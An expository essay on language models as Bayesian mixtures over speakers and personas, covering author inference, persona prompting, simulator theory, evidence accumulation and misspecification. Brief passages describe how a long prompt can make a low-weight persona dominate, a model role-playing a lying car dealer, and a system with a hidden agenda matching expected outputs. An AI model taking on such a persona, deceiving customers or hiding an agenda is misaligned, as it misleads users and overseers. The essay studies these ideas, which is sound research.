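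Bayes' rule explains how such a contradictory collection can teach a network to write consistent articles. On the same assumptions, the first proposition is equally likely to come from either set. If it comes from A, a B-type author can't have written it, and the weights become 2/3 on an A-type author and 1/3 on an O-type author. The second proposition then comes from A with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. After five A-propositions in a row, the weight on an A-type author is 32/33, and the sixth comes from A with a probability of about 98.5%. The network starts without choosing an author. Its first few propositions are partly a matter of chance, and the later ones have to fit them.

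Andreas then trained a linear classifier to predict the author's type from the network's hidden state at the fifth token, and it was right for 98% of new articles. If each token is one proposition, that is close to the best possible accuracy, because one O-type author in sixteen will list five propositions from the same set by chance. To test the second claim, he started the network from the average hidden state of A-type articles. It produced A-type propositions 89% of the time, and the remaining samples were O-type. So the hidden state contains the author's type and influences what the network writes, but the control is imperfect, since a real A-type author would produce A-type propositions every time.

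Andreas argues that when a network models authors with incompatible beliefs, only the individual authors it models in context have beliefs, so there is no answer to whether the network itself believes that cats are mammals. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested a closely related question by inferring a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and using it to predict the model's responses to new prompts. They found this a useful description of highly capable models. The two views are compatible if one speaker has nearly all the weight on every prompt in the test, because that speaker's beliefs would then look like the model's own. Similarly, if A-type authors wrote almost all of an encyclopedia, their beliefs would look like the encyclopedia's own.

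### The persona mixture

Choi and Li (2024), in *PICLe*, write the mixture for *personas*, a term that covers personality traits, political views and moral beliefs. Following earlier work by Wolf and colleagues, they break a language model's distribution P into persona distributions P_φ with weights α_φ:

P = ∫ α_φ P_φ dφ

For a prompt x and an answer a, they then follow Xie and colleagues:

p(a | x) = ∫ p(a | x, φ) p(φ | x) dφ

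This is the posterior predictive with personas in place of concepts. Choi and Li equate α_φ with p(φ | x), which is right once there is a prompt. Before that, the weight is the prior p(φ). The distinction matters for chat models because further training can change the prior, while a conversation changes only the posterior.

Choi and Li used the formula to choose examples for a prompt. By Bayes' rule, a statement x multiplies the weight on a persona by p(x | φ) / p(x), so the best examples are statements that the persona is much more likely to write than the model is on average. "I like it when people are nice to me" is a poor example for almost any persona, because most other personas would be about as likely to write it. To estimate p(x | φ), they fine-tuned a copy of the model on statements that fit the persona.

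The researchers tested the model on 99 personas, asking whether it would say various statements, half of which fitted the persona. The chat version of Llama-2 gave the persona's answer 65.5% of the time without examples, 79.7% with three random examples of the persona and 88.1% with the three that the formula selected. These results agree with the mixture, but another is harder to reconcile with it. When the researchers told the model to assume a named persona, it scored 53.9%, worse than with no instruction, even though a persona's name ought to be strong evidence for that persona. Perhaps the model's chat training interfered, in which case the base-model formula doesn't fully describe the chat model.

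### Speaker, task, topic, genre and style

A network that uses its context well may not be inferring a speaker. Tasks, topics, genres and styles also persist through a document and help to predict it. What distinguishes a speaker is that the same person can write about taxes and about tomatoes, and can tell a joke or fill in a form. To find out whether a network has inferred a speaker, we have to change the other variables and see what carries over. If c stands for all of them together, the prediction is

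p(next | context) = Σ_s Σ_c p(next | s, c, context) p(s, c | context)

The weights are joint because speakers and subjects are correlated. Tom skis, so a letter about snow is evidence that he wrote it, even before any opinion appears in it.

It can be hard to tell whether a pattern in a prompt comes from the task or the speaker. Suppose a prompt contains ten film reviews, each labeled positive or negative, and every label is wrong. Maybe the task is to give the opposite label, or maybe the labels come from someone who enjoys misleading people. Both explanations predict a wrong label for the eleventh review. But if the next question is about the boiling point of water, only the second explanation gives us reason to expect a wrong answer.

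Even a simple network can represent a speaker's attitude separately from the topic. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review's rating was high or low. When the researchers fixed that unit at one extreme or the other, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews accordingly, sometimes about the same subject, such as a pair of trousers. Attitude and topic are much harder to separate for a man whose only writing is a newsletter about chemtrails. All his documents have the same topic, so the training text can't show which of his habits are his own and which come with the subject.

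Genre can explain away evidence about a speaker. An obituary that calls a dead man generous is weak evidence about its writer, because nearly all obituaries praise the dead. Genre and speaker are harder to separate in an advice column. Three journalists may take turns writing as "Aunt Sally", who is always brisk and a little rude. Her manner is a convention of the column, but she is also a stable character with predictable opinions, so a model can treat her as the speaker when predicting the column's next sentence.

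Spelling and vocabulary are usually good clues to who is writing, but style can be imitated. An opponent parodying a politician copies his phrases to mock him. A reader who goes by style alone will assume the writer holds the politician's beliefs, and will be badly wrong about what comes after the parody ends.

### Authors and characters

Parody is one case where the person who writes a text isn't the one who seems to be talking, and fiction is the most common. Suppose Vera, a very honest novelist, writes about a man called Crane, who tells the police he was at home on Thursday night. He wasn't, and he knows it. Vera is the *author* and Crane is a *character*, so "I was at home" is Crane's lie, not Vera's. We learn a good deal about Crane from it, but almost nothing about how honest Vera is.

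Crane's next line depends on both of them. He would like to avoid any mention of his muddy boots. But Vera wants her readers to suspect him by the end of the chapter, so Crane complains about the cost of having them cleaned. A model that knew only about Crane would give this line too little probability, and one that knew only about Vera wouldn't know how Crane talks. The mixture therefore needs two variables, an author a and a character c:

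p(line | context) = Σ_a Σ_c p(line | a, c, context) p(a, c | context)

The characters can also hold false beliefs that the narrator doesn't share. In another of Andreas's GPT-3 samples, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt describes Pat as a physicist, Pat predicts that they will fall at the same rate. When it describes Pat as someone who has never seen the demonstration, Pat expects the bowling ball to land first, and the narrator explains why this is wrong.

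A liar is harder to model than someone who is mistaken, because what a liar says depends on the listener. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, imagine a base model playing a dishonest car dealer with two customers. One customer knows only the car's mileage, and the other knows only its age. To play the part well, the model has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. Someone who was mistaken about the car would tell both customers the same thing. A model therefore has to represent a speaker as a rule for what to say in each situation, not just as a list of sentences the speaker considers true.

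Language models may not always separate a character from the author reporting on it. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on reactions that stem from a belief about the self. The models learned the belief, and it affected their behavior on unrelated tasks. Half to four-fifths of this effect remained when the training text presented the same sentences as another person's thoughts or as entries in a worksheet. If the models strictly separated author from character, much less of it would have remained. But the experiment changed the models' weights, so it doesn't show whether a quotation in a prompt has a similar effect.

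### Individuals and bundles of traits

We can think of a speaker as a particular individual, such as Tom, or as a bundle of traits, such as being impatient, well informed and fond of snow. For a writer who appears often in the training text, the difference hardly matters. If the text contains Tom's views on skiing and on income tax, a model can recognise him from the first and predict the second. But most prompts come from people the model can't recognise. It can only predict their views on tax from the views of similar people, so it needs to have learned which traits go together.

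Suppose that 20% of the people who comment on a website distrust experts. Of these, 60% would say that the moon landing was faked and 70% would recommend an untested cancer cure. Among the other commenters, the figures are 2% and 10%. Before a stranger has written anything, the chance that she would recommend the cure is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 22%. If she then says that the moon landing was faked, the probability that she distrusts experts rises to 88%, and the chance that she would recommend the cure rises to 63%. Her remark about the moon changes the estimate for the cure because distrust of experts makes both opinions more likely, even though the two subjects are unrelated.

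Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, build this into their account of pretraining text. In their account, a persona shared by a group of writers comes first, then a writer with that persona, and then the text. They tested it by training small transformers on arithmetic written by seven artificial agents. Each of four operators had a true and a false meaning, so the same expression could equal 5 for one agent and 1 for another. Three agents, A, B and C, used all four operators. The other four agents used only three of the operators, and the researchers tested how the transformers completed those agents' equations with the fourth.

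In one version of the data, A and B were nearly always truthful and C nearly always untruthful. The network then predicted that agent G, who had been truthful on three operators, would be truthful on the fourth, and that agent D, who had been untruthful, would remain so. In the other version, A, B and C were each truthful on two operators, with little overlap. The network then predicted that G would be wrong on the fourth operator, because the agent most like G on the first three was wrong there. So a network can extend a trait to a new subject, but only if that trait is consistent across subjects in its training data. The task was easier than real text in one respect, because each equation began with a token that named its agent, so the network didn't have to infer who was writing.

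Language models show similar effects on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people on the internet often answer wrongly. Andreas reports that a prompt that gave truthful answers to other questions and attributed them to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to less than 20%. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned the Alpaca model on truthful answers, which raised its score on unrelated questions from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on two ordinary sets of questions didn't help, so practice at answering questions isn't the explanation. But Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer. A model could learn this pattern without learning anything about honest speakers. On a second set of questions about misconceptions, the score rose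 only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

*Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues, 2024) tested how well ChatGPT could predict a real person's opinions from one other opinion. The data came from a survey in which 564 Americans rated 64 controversial statements from −3 (certainly false) to +3 (certainly true). Nine independent factors accounted for most of the pattern in their answers, including one covering ghosts and other supernatural beliefs and another covering partisan politics. When ChatGPT was given only a respondent's demographic details, its average error was 1.70 points. Adding one of the respondent's opinions reduced the error to 1.34 if it came from the same factor as the opinion being predicted, but only to 1.67 if it came from a different factor. The bundle view predicts this difference, because a factor is a group of opinions that go together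 in the population.

More evidence about a person doesn't always make a model much better at predicting their opinions. Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, gave nine models an average of 16 earlier opinions from each user of a debate website and asked whether the user would agree with a new statement. The earlier opinions raised the models' average score from 50.5%, close to chance, to 56.5%. Demographic details alone raised it to 56.0%, and both together raised it to 57.8%. The earlier opinions clearly helped with subjects like sport and entertainment, but added little to demographics in politics and religion. The low scores could mean that the models are poor at inferring speakers or that opinions on a debate website are hard to predict, and the study can't separate these explanations.

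### Role play and simulators

Shanahan and colleagues describe a dialogue system built on a base model in two ways. In the simpler description, the system role-plays one character. A hidden text at the start introduces the character and gives some sample dialogue, and the model continues the dialogue as that character. The second description draws on a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus. In it, the model and its sampling procedure together are a *simulator*, and the characters are *simulacra*. At each point in the conversation, the system maintains a "superposition" of the characters that fit the text so far. Shanahan and colleagues define this superposition as a distribution over simulacra, so it is what we have been calling a posterior over speakers, and it narrows as the conversation goes on.

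Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it. A language model asked to "think of an object" writes nothing down and gives answers consistent with its previous ones. Suppose that a cat, a dog and a trout are still possible and equally likely, and the next question is whether the object has fur. A player with a fixed object says yes in two games out of three. A model that samples from the posterior predictive says yes with probability 2/3, and if it says yes, the trout is ruled out. Over many games, the person and the model produce each transcript equally often. They differ only if we regenerate the last answer, where the object is named. The person will always name the same object, but the model may say "cat" one time and "dog" the next. According to Shanahan and colleagues, the model is no more committed to one character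 than to one object.

Shanahan and colleagues also claim that a conversation can overwrite the original character, so that the role itself changes. This goes beyond the mixture, in which a conversation changes only the weights on fixed speakers. To include a friendly character who turns cold after an insult, the mixture needs either a separate speaker for that character from the beginning or speakers whose moods can change, like the hidden states in Xie and colleagues' documents. Shanahan and colleagues also speak of an infinity of characters. A mixture over the individuals in the training text can't supply them, but a mixture over bundles of traits can, by combining familiar traits in new ways.

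Shanahan and colleagues also argue that the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, and that there is no true voice behind the characters. The mixture neither supports nor contradicts this, because it specifies only the probabilities of the next token, and a system with an agenda could produce the same probabilities for as long as that suited its agenda. They deliberately take no position on whether the characters exist as separate parts of the network.

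### From the mixture to the Assistant

Shanahan and colleagues limit their account to base models. They say that the effect of reinforcement learning on it is unclear, and that the distinction between simulator and simulacra may start to break down. Others have extended it to chat models anyway. *janus simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, passes on a reading of ChatGPT as a GPT model that simulates a character called the Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant. The argument that such a model infers the Assistant's character from the chat itself has four premises:

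1. Pretraining text is a mixture over speakers.
2. The network approximates the posterior predictive of that mixture.
3. Fine-tuning changes only the weights on speakers.
4. In a chat, the Assistant's earlier turns are evidence about who the Assistant is.

Therefore, the Assistant's next turn expresses a character inferred from its earlier ones.

The first two premises concern base models. The third carries the mixture over to chat models, and the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues is a less strict version of it. The fourth identifies the speaker of the next turn with the speaker of the earlier ones, so that their likelihoods count. If a_1, …, a_n are the Assistant's turns so far, and we ignore anything that the user's turns reveal about the Assistant, the weight on a speaker s is

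p(s | conversation) ∝ p(s) × p(a_1 | s, text before a_1) × … × p(a_n | s, text before a_n)

where p(s) is the weight after fine-tuning. The argument doesn't say how much the character will change. If fine-tuning has left a rude Assistant with a weight of 0.01%, then one turn that is ten times more likely from a rude Assistant than from a polite one raises that weight to only about 0.1%. Four such turns bring it to about even odds.

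## How fast evidence about a speaker accumulates

Most sentences are much weaker evidence about who wrote them than a rude turn is about the Assistant. How much text we need to identify its speaker depends on how the evidence from revealing and ordinary sentences adds up.

### The update, sentence by sentence

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its sentences, each given the sentences before it, so the log-likelihood ratio between two speakers a and b is a sum with one term per sentence. With x_1, …, x_n as the sentences so far, the posterior log odds are

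log [p(a | x_1, …, x_n) / p(b | x_1, …, x_n)] = log [p(a) / p(b)] + Σ_i log [p(x_i | x_<i, a) / p(x_i | x_<i, b)]

where x_<i stands for the sentences before the i-th. If a is writing, the average value of each term in the sum is the KL divergence of a's next sentence from b's, so on average the log odds move towards the true speaker, although a single sentence can move them the other way.

Suppose a text comes from a careful expert, who is wrong in 5% of sentences, or a prankster, who is wrong in 50%. The prior probability is 0.9 for the expert and 0.1 for the prankster. The reader can tell which sentences are wrong, each speaker's errors are independent, and the two write alike in every other way. The log odds that the speaker is the prankster start at log(1/9) = −2.20. A wrong sentence adds log(0.50/0.05) = 2.30, and a correct one adds log(0.50/0.95) = −0.64.

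| Text so far | Log odds on the prankster | Weight on the prankster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2.20 | 0.10 |
| One wrong sentence | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Two wrong sentences | 2.41 | 0.92 |
| Two wrong, then three correct | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Two wrong, then four correct | −0.16 | 0.46 |

It takes about 3.6 correct sentences (2.30/0.64) to offset one wrong one. Correct sentences are weak evidence for the expert because the prankster also writes them half the time. The evidence balances when about 22% of the sentences are wrong. A higher share favours the prankster in the long run, even if the real writer is neither of the two.

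If the prankster is writing, the log odds rise by an average of 0.5 × 2.30 − 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.83 *nats* (the unit for natural logarithms) per sentence. At this rate, the average log odds reach zero after 2.20/0.83, or about 2.6, sentences. Individual texts vary a lot. Half of the prankster's texts pass even odds with the first sentence, because it is wrong. The others open with a correct sentence and then need at least two wrong ones, so the average wait across all the prankster's texts is about 3.4 sentences. If the expert is writing, the evidence for the expert grows by only 0.49 nats per sentence, because errors, which provide the strongest evidence, are rare.

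The formula conditions each sentence on the ones before it, which matters when a text repeats itself. Suppose the text gives the wrong date for a battle and then repeats it nine times. An expert who had made that slip would probably repeat it too, so each repetition has a likelihood ratio close to one. The text contains little more than 2.3 nats of evidence, but counting every repetition as a new error would give 23. Bigelow and colleagues found that evidence accumulates less than proportionally with the number of examples, so real models also seem to give less weight to later evidence.

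### Small priors, rare remarks and unraised subjects

The prior enters the formula only through its logarithm, so even a very small prior causes just a short delay. The table shows how many sentences by the prankster, at 0.83 nats each, bring the average log odds to zero.

| Prior on the prankster | Sentences to even odds |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 |
| 1 in a million | 16.6 |
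| 1 in a billion | 25.0 |

If the prankster were ten times rarer, identifying them would take fewer than three more sentences. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove a related result in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. A long enough prompt of the right kind can make a mixture component dominate, however small its initial weight, as long as it stays distinguishable from the rest.

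The divergence between the speakers matters much more than the prior, because halving the divergence doubles the amount of text needed. When the speakers differ only slightly, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the difference. Suppose two people write alike except that one uses the word "indeed" in 21% of sentences and the other in 20%. The divergence is then about 0.0003 nats per sentence, and from a prior of 0.1 it would take about 7,000 sentences to reach even odds.

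At the other extreme, one remark can be enough to identify the speaker. Suppose the prankster claims that the moon is made of cheese in one sentence out of 50, and the expert does so in one out of 100,000, perhaps when quoting a nursery rhyme. When the claim appears, it adds log 2,000 = 7.6 nats to the log odds in favor of the prankster, enough to outweigh almost twelve correct sentences. A sentence without the claim subtracts only 0.02 nats. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to any particular text, where the log odds may change slowly for pages and then jump.

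Whether a reader can tell two speakers apart depends on what the text is about as well as on who they are. Suppose two gardeners would write exactly the same things about roses but disagree about vaccines. Every sentence about roses has a likelihood ratio of one and adds nothing to the log odds, so even after a thousand pages about roses the reader still has only the prior. A single question about vaccines could then tell the gardeners apart.

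### When the model writes the text

Now suppose a perfect model of the expert-and-prankster mixture writes the text itself instead of reading someone else's, drawing each sentence from its posterior predictive. The first sentence is wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.095. A wrong sentence raises the prankster's weight from 0.10 to 0.53, and a correct one lowers it to 0.055. The expected weight after the first sentence is 0.095 × 0.53 + 0.905 × 0.055 = 0.10, the same as the starting weight.

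This holds for any speaker s and at every step:

Σ_x p(x) p(s | x) = Σ_x p(s) p(x | s) = p(s)

The martingale property also applies to the weight on a speaker, so the weight on the prankster stays at 0.1 on average across runs, even though it changes within each run. After a wrong first sentence, the second is wrong with a probability of 29%, compared with 7.5% after a correct one. Early sentences therefore influence later ones, and the weight moves towards zero or one. A theorem by Joseph Doob, which *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* applies to language models, guarantees that the weight settles at some value in each run. Our two speakers differ in how likely each sentence is to be wrong, so that value can only be zero or one. Since the average has to remain 0.1, the weight on the prankster settles at one in a tenth of runs and at zero in the rest, where the expert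 is the speaker.

The result is the same as if someone had drawn a speaker at the start and let that speaker write everything. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) note this equivalence for a single action in *Shaking the foundations*. It also holds for a whole text, because the next-sentence probabilities multiply to Σ_s p(s) p(text | s), the original mixture. Andreas's encyclopedia network wrote consistent articles for the same reason.

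Text the model writes itself therefore can't make an unlikely speaker likely on average, and it rarely does so in individual runs. If a speaker starts with weight p, the chance that the weight ever reaches a higher value w is at most p/w. For a speaker that starts at one in a million, the chance of ever reaching even odds is at most two in a million. The 17 sentences calculated above would be enough if the prankster were writing them, but a model that gives the prankster so little weight hardly ever writes such a series.

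Suppose the expert is never wrong, so one wrong sentence proves that the prankster is speaking and no later sentence can change that conclusion. An error is possible at every step but not inevitable, because each correct sentence halves the odds that the prankster is speaking. The chance that the next sentence is wrong falls from 5% at the start to about 0.005% after ten correct sentences, and the chance of any error in an endless text is 10%.

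Limited memory changes this argument. Suppose the model reads only the last ten sentences and treats them as the entire text. Then the odds on the prankster can't fall below their value after ten correct sentences, so an error will eventually occur, after about 18,000 sentences on average. The prankster isn't permanent either, because the last error leaves the model's memory after ten correct sentences in a row, which takes about 2,000 sentences on average to happen. A very long run therefore switches back and forth between speakers, and the prankster still writes about a tenth of it on average.

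The balance also depends on the model sampling from its own unaltered probabilities. Many systems use a lower *temperature*, a setting that makes likely continuations likelier. If we square the probabilities of a correct and a wrong first sentence and rescale them, the chance of a wrong one drops from 9.5% to 1.1%, and the prankster's average weight after that sentence falls from 0.10 to 0.06. Editing a wrong sentence into the model's earlier text instead raises the weight to 0.53 in every run, so there are no runs with correct sentences to balance it.

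### Evidence about the speaker and evidence about the world

Ortega and colleagues show how treating a model's own words as evidence can mislead it. In their example game, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who always knows where the prize is, then has to play without being told. It picks a box at random. Because the expert's choice always revealed the prize, the model predicts with certainty that its own box contains the prize, though the true chance is one half.

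In their solution, a model's own action counts as an *intervention*, a choice made from outside the process that generated the data. An intervention a leaves out the factor for how likely the expert was to choose a. Only the observation o that follows counts as evidence about the hidden variable θ:

p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) p(o | θ, a)

Ortega and colleagues add that whether the choice of a box is evidence about the prize's location depends on what causes what. The choice would have been good evidence if it had determined where the prize went. The speaker of a generated text is closer to this second case. No expert or prankster existed before the model wrote its first sentence, so the model can't be mistaken about which of them was there.

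Applying the intervention formula to the speaker would remove the text's consistency. With no outside observations, the prankster's weight would stay at 0.1, and each sentence would be wrong with probability 0.095 regardless of the earlier ones. A ten-sentence text would still have 0.95 errors on average, but the errors would be spread more evenly across texts. Only 1.1% of texts would have four or more errors, compared with 8.4% when the model conditions on what it has written.

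A model can treat its own guesses as evidence because it learned from text by human writers, who usually know something about what they describe. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that lacks information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author have usually looked at the paper, so the model treats the name in the text as evidence that Maxwell wrote it and builds on that guess. The model may consistently imitate a knowledgeable speaker without having that speaker's knowledge.

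A model that is uncertain about the speaker can also mispredict its own later actions, which distorts its current choices. In a card game by Douglas and colleagues, a player picks diamonds or hearts in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a game that opens with hearts wins half the time, and any other game loses. A model trained on random players and asked for a winning game opens with diamonds only a third of the time, because random players who open with diamonds usually pick hearts later and lose. The model itself would win every time it opened with diamonds, because it always continues with diamonds when asked to win.

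Retraining the model on its own winning games corrects this. The share of diamond openings rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5, and approaches one. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining also removes the error in the prize game. They note that reinforcement learning from human feedback also trains chat models on their own outputs, so a chat model may respond to its earlier text differently from a model that has only learned to predict text written by others.

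### Self-written text in real models

Real models respond to their own earlier answers. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) told 22 open-weight models to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey. Armstrong filled in each model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, with either yes or no, and measured how changing that word affected the log odds of a yes to another question about the same subject. The first answer shifted the second, and for some pairs of questions a yes made another yes less likely.

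A mixture over survey respondents would produce such effects, because people who call chess a sport differ in their other opinions from people who don't. But removing a single direction, the same one for all topics, from the network's internal activations left at most 17% of the effect in any model. This suggests that one answer influences the next in a fairly general way, since a detailed posterior over respondents would presumably need more than one dimension. Armstrong didn't compare the shifts with correlations in real surveys, so we can't tell whether the shifts are the right size.

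The mixture's more distinctive prediction is that the average stays constant, but real models often deviate from this. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* gave models 50 random zeros and ones and had them continue the list. When the models added 25 numbers, the averages mostly stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 as the main exception. When they added 100, the averages fell outside that range more often. Part of the reason may be that small failures add up. A model with a 1% chance of losing track of the task at each step would lose track at least once in 22% of the short continuations and 63% of the long ones.

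In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) looked for drift in written reasoning. They had a second model rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly a text supported a claim at the beginning and end of the reasoning. The claims concerned future events, disputed values and the acceptance of academic papers. They then fitted a straight line to predict the change in the rating from the initial rating. The slope should be zero for a Bayesian reasoner, but it was positive in most settings, so claims that started high tended to rise further relative to those that started low. Random errors in the first rating would push the slope below zero, so these errors can't explain the positive slopes. Reasoning of this kind strengthens the initial opinion more than the mixture allows. On forecasting questions, steeper slopes went with less accurate answers.

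Error rates can rise in the same way. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn but became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. Models were less accurate on turn 100 when the history contained more errors. Very large models were nearly perfect on that turn after an error-free history, so the length of the text wasn't the main problem for them.

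The mixture predicts that planted errors will lead to more errors, since they are evidence for a careless speaker, but it doesn't predict that accuracy will fall when the model writes its own history. In that case, the many correct answers should make a careful speaker more likely and offset the occasional error. Earlier errors didn't lower the accuracy of Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before each answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues observed that this reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers, and they suggest that reinforcement learning had trained the models more toward solving the task than toward continuing the text.

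Some effects of an earlier error may not involve inference about a speaker. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports on models that received a wrong draft solution and correctly judged it wrong. In the Game of 24, where the player combines given numbers to make 24, the draft generally still influenced the structure of their later attempts. Some models recovered part of their accuracy or did better than without a draft, while GPT-OSS-20B remained much worse. Even a careless speaker would have reason to abandon a draft they had just rejected, so a tendency to copy from the context explains this influence better than an inference about who is writing.

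## What must be true of the pretraining text

The arithmetic for the expert and the prankster was easy because each text was unsigned and had one writer throughout, who was one of two known candidates and made errors independently. Very little pretraining text is like that. We can write almost any distribution over text as a mixture of some kind, so we can't refute the first premise outright by pointing to real documents. But the simple mixture behind those calculations doesn't fit real documents, and most of the changes that would make it fit also make the speaker harder to infer.

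### Documents with several speakers

Researchers can guarantee a single source per document by generating the data themselves. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a network trained on sequences that each come from a newly sampled artificial language, so one latent variable governs the whole sequence. Natural documents can have several sources. A gardening forum thread might have a dozen participants, an interview has two, and a news report may quote five people who contradict each other.

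Suppose the expert and the prankster take turns posting in one thread. Overall, 27.5% of the sentences are wrong. Because this is above the break-even rate of about 22%, a reader who assumes a single writer grows more and more confident that the prankster wrote everything. This reader then expects half of all further sentences to be wrong, including the expert's.

The repair is to make the latent variable a *cast*, with one speaker s_j for each participant j, and to keep track of whose turn it is. If the text marks the turns and the participants are independent draws from the prior, the posterior splits into a separate one for each participant:

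p(s_j | context) ∝ p(s_j) × Π p(x_t | s_j, x_<t), with the product over j's own turns

Only the prankster's posts now count as evidence about the prankster. Everyone else's posts still matter as part of x_<t, because the prankster is replying to them. For example, a curt answer to an insult is weaker evidence of a bad temper than a curt answer to a compliment.

Real participants aren't independent draws. For example, people who post on a chemtrails forum resemble one another, so one member's opinions are evidence about a member who hasn't posted yet. Some texts, such as novels that leave out "he said", also don't label the speakers, so a reader has to work out who speaks each line as well as what that person is like. Ten unlabeled lines between two people could be assigned to speakers in 1,024 ways, although the convention that speakers alternate rules out nearly all of them.

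Developers often pack several documents into one training sequence, which can also put unrelated speakers together. One of Nora's letters may follow a stranger's tax return, and the network then has to learn that a document boundary cancels what it had inferred about the speaker. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, stopped their networks from using one document in a sequence to predict another. This sped up training by 25% for a 1.6-billion-parameter model and improved its later performance.

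### Speakers who change

A speaker can change over time. In a diary that covers thirty years, the author at fifty may disagree with the author at twenty. A newspaper columnist changes his mind about taxes, and Crane, the liar in Vera's novel, may have become honest by the last chapter. If we assume the speaker is fixed, Bayes' rule gives a sentence from the first page as much weight as one from the last.

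A simple alternative lets the speaker change. Before each new sentence, there is a probability h that a fresh draw from the prior replaces the current speaker. If w is the weight on a speaker after the last sentence, the weight before the next one is

(1 − h) w + h p(s)

and the next sentence then changes it by Bayes' rule as usual. Take h = 5% and the old prior of 0.1 on the prankster. After 100 correct sentences, a reader who assumes a fixed speaker has log odds of −66 on the prankster, and would need 29 wrong sentences in a row to reach even odds. A reader who allows for changes still gives the prankster about 1%, and two wrong sentences bring that to one half.

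The second reader also forgets. Suppose two wrong sentences have raised the weight on the prankster to 0.92, and the text then turns to roses, about which the expert and the prankster would write identically. The reader who assumes a fixed speaker keeps the weight at 0.92, while the second reader's weight drifts back towards the prior and reaches about 0.50 after fourteen sentences. At the start of a sentence, no amount of evidence can push the second reader's weight on the prankster above 0.955 or below 0.005. Such a limit is one possible reason Bigelow and colleagues found that evidence accumulates less than proportionally in real models.

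A reader who allows for changes of speaker predicts only slightly worse when none happen. The chance of no replacement in n sentences is (1 − h)^n, so the reader's extra log loss is at most log(1/(1 − h)), or 0.05 nats, per sentence, plus the usual one-off loss from the prior. The best value of h depends on the document, and a good predictor would learn from its training text that speakers change more often in an unmarked forum thread than in a signed column.

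But a fresh draw is too crude a model of most people. A columnist who changes his mind about taxes keeps using cricket metaphors. A better latent variable would have a stable part, such as dialect and life history, and a part that can change. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model on a description that can change in this way. They split each document into segments and give the model a separate set of descriptive features for each one.

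### A speaker outside the support

A prompt may also come from somebody unlike any speaker in the mixture. Suppose a third writer is wrong in 20% of sentences, and the reader knows only the expert and the prankster. The divergences of the two known speakers from the real one are

KL(20% ‖ 5%) = 0.2 log(0.2/0.05) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.95) = 0.140
KL(20% ‖ 50%) = 0.2 log(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) = 0.193

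On average, each sentence shifts the log odds by the difference between the two, which is 0.053 nats in favor of the expert. The reader therefore becomes certain, wrongly, that the expert is writing. From then on, the reader expects 5% of sentences to be wrong, a quarter of the true rate, and further reading doesn't correct this.

This is an instance of a general result. Kleijn and van der Vaart showed in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* that when the prior excludes the distribution that produced the data, the posterior concentrates near the members of the support with the smallest KL divergence from it. For a finite list of speakers and independent sentences, the law of large numbers is enough to prove this, as long as one speaker is strictly nearest. For larger families, the usual condition on the prior isn't always sufficient, and *On Posterior Concentration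 in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples where it fails. Kleijn and van der Vaart later extended the Bernstein–von Mises theorem to misspecified models, and *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) lists the conditions they needed.

The reader can be slow to converge on the nearest speaker. After 100 sentences by the third writer, the prankster is still the more likely candidate for about a quarter of texts, because 23 errors are enough to produce that result and the expected number is 20. After 1,000 sentences, this is true of about 7% of texts. By then the reader is nearly always more than 99% sure of one candidate or the other, so this confidence doesn't show that the reader has found the right speaker. The reader could notice the problem by comparing the text's error rate with the expert's 5%. Bayes' rule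 doesn't include that check, since it only compares the candidates with each other.

Weighting the expert's prediction by 2/3 and the prankster's by 1/3 gives 2/3 × 0.05 + 1/3 × 0.50 = 0.20, exactly the third writer's true rate. The posterior doesn't stay at those weights because, in this mixture, either the expert or the prankster wrote the entire text. If the mixture also included a speaker who writes like the expert in two sentences out of three and like the prankster in the other, the posterior would concentrate on that speaker.

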